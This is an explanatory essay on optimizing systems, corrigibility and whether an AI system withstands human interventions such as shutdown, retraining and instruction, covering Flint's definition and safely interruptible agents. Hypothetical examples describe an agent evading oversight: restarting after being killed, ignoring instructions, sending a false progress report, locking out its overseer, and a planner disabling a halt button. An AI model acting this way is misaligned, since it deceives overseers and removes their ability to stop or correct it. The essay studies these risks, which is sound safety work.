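# Whether human interventions fall among the disturbances that an AI optimizer can withstand

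## What does it mean for an optimizing system to withstand a perturbation?

An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A house with a thermostat is one example. If someone opens a window in January, the temperature drops and the heating comes on, and an hour after the window closes the rooms are back at 20 degrees. But the house does not recover from a fire or a cut in the gas supply. All optimizing systems recover from some disturbances and not from others, so calling a system robust means little without saying which disturbances it can withstand.

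The disturbances that matter most to people who work on AI safety are human interventions, such as switching an AI system off, blocking its actions, correcting it, giving it new instructions or retraining it. An AI system's *overseer* consists of the people who watch it and can intervene in these ways, together with their tools and institutions. An AI system is *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. This raises the question of whether an AI system recovers from its overseer's interventions, as the house recovers from the open window, and whether that changes as AI systems grow more capable. People usually want a system to recover from disturbances so that it can finish its job despite obstacles, but they want this less when the obstacle is a person trying to stop the job.

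### The definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. The system must also keep tending towards the same target set despite perturbations, which are changes to its state that come from outside its own dynamics.

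His everyday example is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the crew puts up new ones the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. If someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, no crew is left to build the house. Billiard balls in motion fail the test, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge puts it in. A capped bottle of water keeps the water inside, but it fails because the states in which the water is inside make up both the basin and the target, so the system doesn't move from a larger set of states to a smaller one.

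Under this definition, an optimizing system needs no mind, no intention, and no separate part that does the optimizing. A tree qualifies because it still grows towards its full size after losing leaves, branches or even its trunk, although nobody can identify a separate part that does the growing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier measure of optimization is based on how improbable the final state would be without an agent at work. Flint instead considers what happens when somebody interferes along the way, which is much closer to what an overseer needs to know.

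He compares optimizing systems along three lines.

- *Robustness* is the number of dimensions along which one can perturb the system without changing where it ends up, and how far one can push along each. A self-driving car copes with being somewhere else on the road. It does not cope with altered bits in the memory that holds its control code.
- *Duality* is the extent to which one can tell the engine (the part that optimizes) from the object (the part that it optimizes). A robot that moves a vase has high duality. A tree has almost none.
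- *Retargetability* is the ease with which a microscopic change gives the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. A few memory cells will do it for the robot. For the tree, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

Highly dualistic systems often withstand perturbations to the object but are easily disrupted by perturbations to the engine. The robot adjusts if someone shifts the vase, but it stops if someone cuts one of its wires. Some engines do have some tolerance. For example, an AI system that runs on many servers may keep working when one of them fails.

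According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by a research group in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The group counts any system with an attractor, a set of states into which the system settles, as an optimizer, though a boring one. It considers agents the more interesting class.

### A program that finds the square root of two

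Flint's clearest example is a few lines of Python that use gradient descent to find a value of *x* that minimizes (*x*² − 2)². That function has two valleys, with floors at √2 and −√2, and a hump between them at 0. On each pass, the program computes the slope at its current estimate of *x*, which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the estimate. It stops when the slope is within 0.00000001 of zero. If the starting estimate is 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After about 1,300 passes, the program stops within a billionth of √2.

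Unlike with most software, a programmer can pause the program halfway with a debugger, overwrite the estimate with another number, let it continue, and still get √2. The perturbation changes every later step of the computation but not the answer. Flint also allows any number as the starting estimate, which would make the basin include every number the computer can represent, but the arithmetic contradicts this. One pass turns *x* into *x*(1.008 − 0.004*x*²), and the effect on particular values can be checked with a pocket calculator.

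| Estimate overwritten with | Slope there | Next estimate | Where the loop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,920 | 6.08 | √2 |
| −1 | 4 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 20 | 31,840 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 22 | 42,416 | −20.416 | √2 |
| 0 | 0 | none: the loop halts | 0 |
| 30 | 107,760 | −77.76 | nowhere: the estimate diverges |

Overwriting the estimate with 10 has the result described in the example. The estimate drops to 6.08, then to 5.23, and eventually converges to √2. Overwriting it with −1 puts it in the other valley, where it converges to −√2. At 20, the slope is so steep that a single step carries the estimate across both valleys to −11.84, and from there it converges to −√2.

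When the loop starts at 0, the top of the hump, the slope is zero. The stopping rule tests only for flatness, so the loop halts at once and returns 0, whose square is not 2. When the loop starts at 30, each step overshoots by more than the one before, taking the estimate to −77.76, then about 1,802, then about −23 million. After six passes the estimate is larger than 10¹⁶⁷, and Python stops with an overflow error when it tries to square it. The estimates grow this way from any starting point farther from 0 than √502, about 22.4, where a step lands at exactly the same distance on the other side of 0.

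In the row for 22, the program recovers even though 22 is further from √2 than 20 is, because the estimate jumps across the valleys twice and comes back on the right side. Between about 15.9 and 22.4, the outcomes alternate between −√2 and √2 in ever thinner bands, starting with −√2. So no single distance separates the overwrites that the program withstands from those it does not.

Changes to parts of the computer other than the estimate can also stop the program from reaching its target. Killing the process yields no answer, whatever the estimate was. Changing the sign of the step size, a single bit, makes the program climb instead of descend. From 1 it moves to 0.996 and eventually converges to 0, as it does from any estimate between −√2 and √2. This is a small example of retargeting, since the altered program still converges from a range of starting points, but to a different place. Flint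 restricts his claim of robustness to the dimension of the current estimate, but even within that dimension the claim holds only for some overwrites.

−√2 also solves *x*² = 2, so whether it counts as a failure depends on what we wanted. The program withstands overwrites with −1 and with 20 if the target set contains both roots, but withstands neither if the set contains only the positive root. Nothing in the machine determines which target set is the right one. We must choose the target beforehand, because otherwise we could call any outcome the target. *Defining optimization* lists choosing the target afterwards among the difficult cases a good definition has to deal with.

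### The tolerated set

These cases suggest what a statement about robustness has to contain. Let *X* be the set of states of the system, and let φₜ(*x*) be the state that *x* evolves into after an undisturbed time *t*. Let *A* be the target set and *T* a time limit. The basin, for that time limit, is the set of states from which the system is in its target set when the time is up:

B = { *x* in *X* : φ_T(*x*) is in *A* }

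A perturbation *p* is a function that takes a state to another state, and *P* is the class of perturbations under discussion: overwrites of one variable, say, or things a burglar could do to a building site in one night. The tolerated set at state *x* is then

Tol(*x*) = { *p* in *P* : *p*(*x*) is in B }

An optimizing system withstands a perturbation if it still reaches its target in time afterward. The set of perturbations it withstands can change with the system, its target, its state and the time limit.

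Whether a system withstands a perturbation can depend on its state when the perturbation occurs. Suppose the perturbation adds 8 to the square-root program's estimate. If the program has settled at √2, the estimate moves to 9.41 and then returns to √2. If somebody has just overwritten the estimate with 10, it moves to 18 and ends at −√2.

The time limit matters too. Flint suggests one because every real system eventually runs out of power and decays, so nothing is an optimizing system forever. With a time limit, a long enough delay makes a system fail just as stopping it would. After an overwrite with 10, for example, the program needs about 1,300 more passes to satisfy its stopping rule. Someone who collects the estimate after 500 passes gets a number that is still off by about 0.0002. Whether the program withstood the overwrite depends on how much time it had and how accurate the estimate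 has to be.

Physicists who study turbulence use much the same picture. *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014) classifies disturbances by where they put the system. If the system is still inside the basin, it returns to its old state; if it is outside, it goes to another stable state; if it is exactly on the boundary, it goes to an unstable state that lies within the boundary. The smallest disturbance that touches the boundary is called the "minimal seed". For the square-root program at rest, with √2 as the only target, the minimal seed is a downward push of 1.41, which takes it to 0. An upward push must be almost 14.5 to change the outcome. We therefore can't tell much from the size of a perturbation, even one as small as the flick of a switch, unless we also know its direction.

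To withstand repeated perturbations, a system also needs enough time to recover between them. Adding 8 to the settled estimate once is harmless. Adding 8 twice, with no pass of the loop in between, brings the estimate to 17.41, from where it goes to −√2. Adding 8 a third time before the loop runs brings it to 25.41, and it diverges. If the program makes one pass between additions, the estimate stays in the basin of √2 but never reaches √2, because it is still between 2.9 and 6.2 when the next 8 is added. The program finishes between additions only if they are more than a thousand passes apart.

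For repeated perturbations, one must also state a maximum rate and check that the system is in a state that can absorb each perturbation when it arrives. A building crew that replaces one wall a night can't keep up with a vandal who removes one every ten minutes. In more complicated systems, perturbations can also build on each other. *Connection between Nonlinear Energy Optimization and Instantons* (2018) works out sets of two and of five perturbations that together carry a system from one stable state to another through a third basin between them.

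### A ball in a valley, with and without a robot

Flint gives the example of a ball rolling in a valley, where the target is the bottom. If someone moves the ball up the slope or shoves it, it rolls back down as long as it stays within the rim. But building a wall across the slope or turning the ball into a cube would stop it permanently.

A robot could be added to the valley and programmed to get the ball to the bottom. If it were intelligent enough, it would lift the ball over the wall, and it could presumably push a cube. Perturbations that would have stopped the system without the robot now only delay it. Flint describes a continuous sequence from the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot, in which systems withstand more and more perturbations. He measures how strongly a system optimizes by its position in that sequence. The idea that a system might one day also withstand an attempt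 to turn the robot off starts from this sequence.

But the robot also adds weak points that the ball and grass alone didn't have, such as wires that can be cut and memory cells that can be altered. Many of these changes are microscopic, and a single flipped bit can wreck a program, whereas few microscopic changes keep a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint distinguishes changes that destroy the robot from changes that give it another goal, such as a flipped sign that makes it carry the ball to the highest point it can find.

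These differ in how much they harm the system. If the robot is destroyed, the valley is still there, and the ball still rolls down unless a wall blocks it. The system has lost what the robot added and little else. If the sign is flipped, the system is worse off than if nobody had built the robot, because the robot now uses the skill that took the ball over walls to push it against gravity. Anyone who can make such a change can also use it to steer the system, which is why Flint sees retargeting as a way to move between basins on purpose.

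Adding the robot widens the tolerated set for perturbations that make sense with or without a robot, such as walls and shoves. It also enlarges the class *P*, because the robot itself can now be perturbed, and at least in the simple case the system withstands few of these new perturbations. A robot that is better at moving balls need not be any better at surviving a cut wire.

The new weak points exist because the robot is also a physical object in the valley. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when theories of rational action treat the agent as something outside the world it acts on. A real agent is made of parts that others can modify, and it has to reason about itself as another physical system. A robot that did this well could take its own wiring into account.

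### Where the definition is too loose

Readers of Flint's essay found several faults with it, and they bear on how much weight the tolerated set can carry.

For a single perturbation, the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition of an optimizing system. If the perturbation leaves the system inside its basin, the system reaches the target by the definition of a basin. If it leaves the system outside, the system does not. The formula for Tol(*x*) therefore mentions only the basin and the class *P*, and an optimizing system is what mathematicians have long called a dynamical system with an attractor. The words are not quite redundant when perturbations are repeated, since the program that receives a push of 8 on every pass stays in its basin forever but never reaches the target. The basin also does not determine which perturbations are worth asking about, which is most of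 what makes the question about human oversight interesting.

A more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. A ball in a valley reaches the bottom of that particular valley, but people ordinarily use "agent" to mean something that could reach its goal in any of a large class of environments, without knowing beforehand which one it would be in. On this view, agency is optimization plus learning. Under a definition without learning, "the danger from optimizing systems" covers epidemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, though the remedies have nothing in common.

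This can be partly answered within the framework. If the state *X* includes the surroundings, then swapping one environment for another is a perturbation, and an agent that learns withstands a great many such swaps. The framework can therefore express the difference, but it does not single it out. The difference matters a good deal for oversight. The engineer who designs a thermostat can list what it will cope with, but a system that learns may come to cope with obstacles that nobody had in mind when they built it, so a test of what it tolerated last year may be a poor guide to what it tolerates today.

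The sharp line around the target set also causes difficulties. Some goals, such as travelling as fast as possible, have no natural target set, because a higher speed would always be better. A score, or utility function, is a more natural description of these goals, and a perturbation can then be measured by how much it lowers the score. A person who intervenes on an AI system and makes it do half of what it would have done has only partly stopped it. One can still define a tolerated set by drawing a threshold, such as at least 90 per cent of the undisturbed score, but the threshold is somebody's choice. The definition is also of little use for programs with no intermediate states worth disturbing, like one that solves *x*² = 2 by algebra in a single step. That limitation is acceptable here, because an overseer can only interrupt something that takes time.

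Finally, the size of a basin depends on how we describe the system. If we give the square-root program a thousand variables that do nothing, and have the loop reset each of them to zero on every pass, the basin includes every combination of values those variables could take, while the target still allows only one. If each variable is 64 bits long, each multiplies the number of states in the basin by 2⁶⁴. The program is now an astronomically stronger optimizer as measured by the ratio of basin to target, but it is no better at finding square roots. We could require the simplest adequate description of the system, but two observers may disagree about which description that is, and there is no limit to how much their ratios could differ.

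This invalidates comparisons such as "system A has a larger tolerated set than system B", unless both sets consist of perturbations from one agreed list. It matters much less for a claim about a specific perturbation. The thousand idle variables do not affect whether the program survives an overwrite with 30. Idle variables also would not affect whether a robot resumes its work after somebody presses its off switch.

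If the square-root program is described by its estimate alone, the description has no state in which the process is dead. Killing the process is then not among the possible perturbations, and the program looks sturdier than it is. Flint therefore insists on starting from the physical machine rather than the mathematics it carries out. For an AI system, that means including the hardware, the power supply and the stored weights (the numbers that training produced), since people act on those when they want to stop it.

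## In what sense is a human intervention a perturbation?

People can undo an AI system's work, block its path, stop or pause the machine it runs on, change its goal, or give it an instruction. If the people are outside the system, each act is a perturbation. But the acts affect different parts of the system, and withstanding them requires different things.

Suppose a company's AI agent (a program in which an AI model takes actions on a computer) is copying customer records from an old server to a new one. It has to finish by six in the morning, and the target set contains the states in which every record is on the new server. An engineer intervenes during the night.

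| Intervention | Acts on | What the engineer does | What withstanding it would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing work | Object | Deletes half of the copied records | The agent copies them again |
| Blocking a path | Environment | Closes the connection between the servers | The agent sends the records through a third machine |
| Stopping or pausing | Engine | Kills or suspends the agent's process | The process starts again and finishes by six |
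| Changing the goal | Target set | Changes the destination in the agent's settings, or retrains its model | The agent restores the old setting, or keeps its old destination despite the retraining |
| Instructing | Input | Types "leave the German customers where they are" | The agent moves them anyway |

Flint's builders cope with someone undoing their work, and the robot in the valley copes with a blocked path. Both disturbances can also happen by accident. A broken cable has the same effect on the records as an engineer closing the connection, so an agent that finds a way around one will probably find a way around the other, unless it has information about which has happened.

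Stopping the engine is different because a dead process can't restart itself. If the copying resumes, something the engineer missed must have restarted it, such as a scheduler, a second copy of the agent, or a colleague who saw that the job had failed. The outcome of a pause depends on the time limit. Suspending the agent for two hours does no harm if the job had three hours to spare, but if it had only one, the job fails just as it would if the agent had been killed.

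Retraining also physically acts on the engine, since it alters the model's weights. But it belongs with changing the goal, because the retrained agent still copies records competently but takes them somewhere else. An intervention's row in the table depends on its effect, so the same physical act can belong in different rows. Deleting a text file undoes work if the file is a copied record, but damages the engine if the file holds the agent's notes on what to do next.

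Instructions are the hardest interventions to classify. People direct Flint's vase-moving robot by writing coordinates into its memory. Replying to a reader, Flint treated each set of coordinates as making a different machine, and suggested a function that takes a goal and returns the machine that pursues it. On that view, giving an instruction is retargeting. But one can also count the instruction as part of the robot's surroundings. Let *y* be the vase's position and *i* the instructed position, and let the target set be all states in which *y* = *i*. If somebody changes *i*, the system leaves its target set and returns once the robot has moved the vase, so under the definition the robot has withstood the instruction by obeying it.

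People who worry about oversight don't mean that by "withstand". To keep the ordinary meaning, we have to fix the target before the intervention and describe it without mentioning the instruction. The target in the table, having every record on the new server, meets both conditions. An agent that obeys the instruction and leaves the German customers' records where they are has therefore failed to withstand it, as the engineer wanted.

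### Inside or outside the system

All of this assumes that the engineer is outside the system. Flint's systems are physically closed and contain both the engine and the object, so we have to decide where to draw the boundary. If the engineer is inside it, her killing the process is part of how the system evolves, just like the copying, and not a perturbation.

One of Flint's readers showed how much can depend on this choice, using the satellite that failed Flint's test. The reader pointed out that the satellite does tend towards an end state, because drag from the thin upper atmosphere gradually brings it down until it is burnt debris on the ground. Many satellites carry thrusters to prevent this.

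If we include the thrusters in the system and take the orbit as the target, the satellite is an optimizing system and drag is a perturbation that it withstands. If we leave the thrusters out and take the ground as the target, the same satellite is an optimizing system as it falls, and firing the thrusters is the perturbation. It withstands this perturbation too if the time limit is long enough, because the fuel eventually runs out.

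Whether the engineer's action counts as a perturbation can change in the same way. If only the agent and the servers are inside the boundary, her killing the process is a perturbation, and the system has failed to withstand it if the copy isn't complete at six. Now suppose the boundary includes her and the target is for the company's records to be where the company wants them. If the agent was copying them to the wrong place, her killing the process is a correction, like firing the thrusters, and the larger system has withstood the agent's mistake.

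We can write the larger system down by letting *h* be the state of the overseer and Φₜ(*x*, *h*) the state that the AI system and the overseer evolve into together after a time *t*. The joint basin for the time limit *T* is then

B_joint = { (*x*, *h*) : the AI system's part of Φ_T(*x*, *h*) is in *A* }

In this description, we ask whether the joint basin contains pairs in which *h* is an engineer who has decided to stop the agent, since there is no act of shutdown to tolerate.

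The two descriptions usually agree. If killing the process always ends the job, then the kill is outside the tolerated set Tol(*x*), and the pairs with a determined engineer are outside the joint basin. The descriptions can disagree when the agent affects the engineer, because Tol(*x*) only describes what happens once a perturbation occurs and doesn't account for anything the agent does to make it less likely. Suppose the agent sends the engineer a false progress report at two o'clock, and she goes to bed instead of killing the process at three. The kill command would still have worked, so it remains outside Tol(*x*), but the pair is inside the joint basin.

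Including people in the system causes another problem, because they may be doing most of the optimizing. An accountant and an accounting program together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, but few people would call the program an optimizer on that basis. One of Flint's readers suggested requiring the system to be robust to any change in what the people in it do. This excludes the accounting program, which needs an accountant who types in the right numbers. But if the requirement really covers any human behaviour, it includes attempts to switch the program off. An AI system would then have to withstand shutdown to count as an optimizer at all, and the question about oversight would be settled by definition, before anyone had looked at a system. To avoid this, the requirement would have to cover a limited list of behaviours.

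For questions about oversight, it seems best to draw the boundary around the AI system and whatever it can use, leave the overseers outside, and check separately what the system does to them. In some cases it is still unclear who belongs inside. If a colleague restarts the agent because she thinks it crashed, this counts as the system recovering if she is inside the boundary, and as a person intervening if she is outside. Anyone who reports such a case should say where they placed her.

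### The flick of a switch

One of Flint's readers objected to his use of size in measuring robustness, because a tiny perturbation, such as flicking an off switch, can stop a powerful optimizing system from optimizing at all. Flint's builders can still finish the house after losing several tonnes of wall, which is a far larger perturbation, by mass or energy, than moving a switch's few grams of plastic by a few millimetres. The reader concluded that we can't measure the size of a perturbation in an interesting way until we know which part of the system does the optimizing, which Flint had hoped we wouldn't need to know.

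To fix this, the reader suggested defining optimization by the computation a system carries out instead of by its outcomes. The reader's first attempt at a definition was that an agent is an optimizer if it plans towards some goal using abstraction. On this definition, the engine is whatever does the planning.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, takes a similar approach to agency, characterizing it by six cognitive abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. He considers it insufficient to treat agents as expected utility maximizers, or to use Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it.

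If optimization is defined by computation, Flint's tree and evolution no longer qualify. The reader admitted that the definition probably needed broadening for this reason, but preferred a vague definition that was right to a precise one that was wrong. The definition is also hard to apply, because recognizing a plan among the trillion weights of a neural network is much harder than checking whether the records have arrived on the new server.

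A more serious problem for an overseer is that the computation alone doesn't determine what it takes to stop the system. The same planning program could run on one laptop or on a thousand machines in six countries, and closing the laptop's lid would stop it only in the first case.

Another reader suggested finding the engine statistically, by measuring how well the present state of a group of parts predicts the group's own future state, after accounting for what the surroundings predict. A robot's atoms score high on this measure, but a brick's presumably would too.

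A more obvious test is to remove a part and see whether the system still reaches its target. This test can err in both directions. Daniel Filan, whose examples Flint discusses, asked whether a person's liver optimizes that person's income, since nobody can earn money without a liver. Filan's answer is no. The liver is necessary for earning money, but that doesn't make it the part that pursues money.

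*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite error. In its example, someone is playing Go fairly well without knowing that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them. If the player starts making terrible moves, dies or vanishes, Shin will take over and play better. Removing the player therefore makes that side more likely to win, even though the player was trying to win.

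An overseer who only wants to stop an AI system can cut off anything it depends on, such as electricity, without finding the part that plans. But killing the process that does the work achieves nothing if a more capable one is ready to replace it. If the output continues without interruption, the overseer might even conclude that they killed the wrong process.

The objection about the switch is a good reason not to rank systems by the size of the perturbations they absorb. But, as with the idle variables, it doesn't affect claims about a particular act. We can ask whether the agent survives a kill command without deciding whether the command is a large or small perturbation.

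### Random, systematic and adversarial perturbations

Classifying perturbations by how they are chosen is often more useful. One reader of Flint's essay credited Dennett with a classification that includes random and adversarial perturbations, and with the view that a system is more agentic if it can withstand more types. The reader couldn't remember the source but suggested it might be *The Intentional Stance*. Systematic perturbations, which follow a fixed pattern regardless of how the system responds, fit between random and adversarial ones.

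The square-root program shows why the type matters. Suppose we remove its stopping rule so that it keeps running after it has settled at √2, and something then moves its estimate by 0.005 after every pass.

- *Random:* A coin toss decides whether each push goes up or down. The pushes mostly cancel out, and the slope pulls the estimate back, so it usually stays within a few hundredths of √2. It could cross the hump at 0 only after a run of tosses so unlikely that we can ignore it.
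- *Systematic:* Every push goes down. Between 0 and √2, the program's largest step back up is about 0.0044, which is less than 0.005. The estimate therefore keeps falling, and it crosses the hump after about a thousand passes.
- *Adversarial:* Somebody watches the program and chooses the direction of each push. Suppose that a programmer has dealt with the systematic pushes by adding 0.005 to the estimate on every pass. The adversary now starts pushing up. The programmer's fix pushes the same way, and the estimate settles near 1.83.

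All the pushes are the same size. The fix cancels the systematic pushes exactly, but it helps an adversary who notices it.

Adversaries also have an advantage when there is only one perturbation. If somebody overwrites the estimate with a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 15, the program returns to √2 about 94 per cent of the time, because it recovers from every positive number in that range. An adversary with the same range would pick a negative number, and the program would never return. The chance of recovering from a random perturbation depends on how much of the class *P* lies inside the tolerated set, whereas an adversary who knows the system needs only one member of *P* that lies outside it.

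Overseers belong to the adversarial class because they watch how the system responds and choose what to do next, even if they aren't hostile. If an engineer kills the agent and it starts again, she might find out why and disable the scheduler, then revoke the agent's password, then pull the plug. To withstand her, the agent has to get through the whole sequence. Engineers sometimes test a service by shutting down its machines at random. An AI system that passes such a test has shown that it can cope with random failures, but not that it can withstand someone who adapts to its responses.

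She is still a weaker adversary than one that always finds the worst perturbation. She may not know about every copy of the agent, and she will rule out some effective measures, such as setting fire to the building, because she wants to keep the records. She also stops intervening once she believes she has succeeded, even if she is wrong.

### Recovering, forestalling and being redirected

Suppose the engineer planned to intervene at 3 a.m., and at 5:30 a.m. the agent is running and copying records. We can't tell from this alone whether the agent has recovered from her intervention, prevented it or been redirected by it.

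If the agent recovered, the log might show that its process stopped at three and restarted five minutes later, with the records still going to the new server. This isn't necessarily defiance, because the operator may have suspended the agent to inspect its work and then resumed it, wanting it to continue where it had stopped. A restart she didn't ask for would worry her much more, even though the copying would look the same.

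If the agent prevented the intervention, the log shows no interruption because the overseer never gave the command. The agent might have locked her out of her account or sent her a false report. If she was planning to stop it from moving the German records, it might have moved them before she logged in. Or it might have done its job so well that she saw no reason to intervene. Employees usually avoid dismissal this way, and no overseer would object to it. So we can't tell from the lack of an intervention whether something went wrong, unless we know how the agent prevented it.

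If it has been redirected, the records are now going to a third server, because she changed the destination at three. The agent may hardly have paused, but it did not withstand the intervention, because it is no longer moving towards its original target. Designers who want a capable system to accept correction try to make correction work like this. The result still depends on the new target. If she mistyped the address, the agent may work around any obstacles and deliver every record to the wrong machine.

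The engineer can distinguish recovery from redirection by checking where the records are going. Forestalling is harder to detect because there is no intervention to examine afterwards. Looking at the tolerated set won't reveal it either.

Philosophers have had a similar problem with claims about what a system would do. Matthew Tugby discusses the "cybernetic" theory of goal-directedness, which has behaviourist roots and became popular in the twentieth century. The theory seems to need counterfactuals, or statements about what would happen if something else happened. Tugby argues that such an account is hard to formulate without counterexamples, circularity or triviality, and that attempts to analyse dispositions such as fragility face very similar difficulties.

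A standard counterexample in the debate about dispositions is a dead wire with a device that makes it live as soon as anything touches it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, but the wire is dead until then.

An off switch could have the reverse problem. While nobody is near it, an inspector would find it properly connected to the power supply. But if the agent would disconnect it on seeing someone reach for it, pressing it would not stop the agent. To discover this, someone has to reach for the switch while the agent can see them and can't tell that it is a test.

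## Why does switching off a weak system work?

If someone cuts the power to a thermostat in winter, the house gets cold and stays cold until someone restores it. The cut takes the house outside its basin of attraction, partly because the thermostat does all the optimizing and nothing takes over when it stops. Breaking any link between the wall socket and the thermostat's relay is enough to stop it.

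Another reason is that the thermostat doesn't detect a hand reaching for the switch, and would do nothing different if it did. The person switching it off therefore needs no special skill or speed, and if she flips the wrong switch, she can try again the next day.

### What a system needs to withstand shutdown

For a system to withstand shutdown through its own response, three conditions must all hold:

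- *It represents the intervention.* Some part of the system registers that a shutdown is coming or has happened.
- *It has the means to avert or undo the shutdown.* This includes being able to find them.
- *Averting the shutdown serves its target.* The system is more likely to reach its target if it keeps running.

The representation can be very simple. A scheduler that restarts a dead process only checks whether the process is running, but that is enough to detect a kill.

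A second copy of the program can also protect a system that meets none of these conditions, but only until an engineer finds and shuts down that copy too.

A thermostat represents the temperature of the room but nothing about its own power supply, and it can only turn the heating on or off. Staying on would help it reach its target temperature, but it can neither represent a shutdown nor prevent one.

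A robot vacuum withstands one threat to its engine, a flat battery. It measures its charge, drives to its dock when the charge is low, and resumes cleaning afterwards. All three conditions hold for this threat because an engineer built in a response to it. They don't all hold when the owner reaches for the power button. The vacuum could drive under the sofa, which might let it finish the floor, but it has no representation of what the owner is about to do.

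"Weak" here means weak at withstanding shutdown, and a system can be weak in this sense while being very strong at something else. A chess engine can look many moves ahead and beat any human player, but the only threats it models are on the board. Its search doesn't include the power switch, and it can't do anything except choose moves, so anyone can switch it off. This is true even if its target is to win the game, which requires staying on because an engine that is off will lose on time. If its target is only the strongest move in the current position, it doesn't matter whether the engine is still running next turn.

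### The same goal with a deeper planner

Sometimes a system represents the interruption and has a way to avoid it, but doesn't plan far enough ahead to see that avoiding it would be worthwhile. Suppose an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every step. The direct path takes 6 steps, but on half of the runs an overseer halts the agent at step 3, which ends the run. A 10-step detour to the goal passes a button that disables the halt.

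On the direct path, the agent earns 50 − 6 = 44 points if the overseer leaves it alone and −3 points if the overseer halts it. The average is therefore ½ × 44 + ½ × (−3) = 20.5. On the detour, the agent always earns 50 − 10 = 40.

Now suppose the agent adds up the points it expects over a fixed number of steps and picks the route with the highest total.

| Route | Value when looking 8 steps ahead | Value when looking 10 steps ahead |
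|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Detour | −8 | 40 |

A planner that looks 8 steps ahead counts the detour's extra steps but doesn't look far enough to find that the detour leads to the goal. It takes the direct path, and the overseer halts it half of the time. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead takes the detour, presses the button, and always reaches the goal. The two planners have the same goal and information about the halt, and differ only in how far ahead they plan.

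The result doesn't depend much on the numbers. If the overseer halts the agent with probability *q*, the direct path is worth 44 − 47*q*, so the detour is better whenever *q* is above about 8.5 per cent. If *q* stays at one half, a planner that looks far enough ahead will accept a detour of up to 29 steps, and the 10-step detour is better as long as the goal is worth more than 11 points. The planner chooses the detour even though staying switched on is not part of its goal.

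The deeper planner prevents the halt but can't recover from one. If the overseer found another way to stop it, it would stop just as the shallower planner does.

### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions from rewards, without planning. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore travel time, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the robot earns by sorting. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

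Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, instead of as part of the task. Normally, the agent follows its own policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When someone interrupts it, it follows a substitute policy π_INT, such as stopping all motion. The probability that it takes action *a* in state *s* is then

θI(*s*) π_INT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θI(*s*)) π(*a* | *s*)

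where I(*s*) is the probability with which the designers want an interruption to start in that state, and θ is a cap that rises towards 1 over time. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still converges to what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid interruptions, or to seek them.

Whether a learning algorithm has this property depends on how it estimates the value of the next state. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values Q(*s*, *a*), one for each action in each state. After earning a reward *r* and arriving in state *s*′, they move the old value towards a new estimate:

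- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over all the actions available in *s*′.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

The factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning is called *off-policy* because it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is called *on-policy* because it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including actions that people force on it.

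Orseau and Armstrong show the consequences in an example with two states, which we can call rooms. In the first room, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second room, where it can earn another 1. With γ = 0.5, always choosing the action that earns 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying in the first room forever is worth 1.8.

Now people begin to interrupt the agent, but only in the second room, where they force it to take an action that earns 0. If they do this at least half the time, going there is worth at most 1.75 to an agent that counts the interruptions. Sarsa counts them, so it learns to stay in the first room. Q-learning also learns that the forced action is worth little, but it values the second room by the best action available there. The forced action doesn't change that value, so the agent keeps going to the second room.

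A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When people force an action, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The same idea applies to the planner with the detour. If it left the possibility of a halt out of its calculations, it would value the direct path at 44 and the detour at 40, so it would choose the direct path however far ahead it planned. It would have information about the button and be able to reach it, but pressing it would no longer serve its target.

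### What the result assumes

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. It covers an agent that people repeatedly interrupt and then allow to continue. It has little bearing on permanent shutdown, after which the agent learns nothing more.

The cap θ has to stay below 1 during learning, so that some interruptions fail, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place might never learn what it could have done there. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − 1/log *t* after *t* steps. With natural logarithms, a signal that lasts for one step would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps, which might be unacceptable in an emergency.

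Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the agent a correct reward function, and they consider only interruptions that work through the mechanism the designers built. If people block a doorway instead, a Q-learning agent will treat it as part of the environment and learn to go another way.

But the result extends beyond simple agents. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version for an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that great skill at optimizing doesn't by itself make an agent avoid interruptions.

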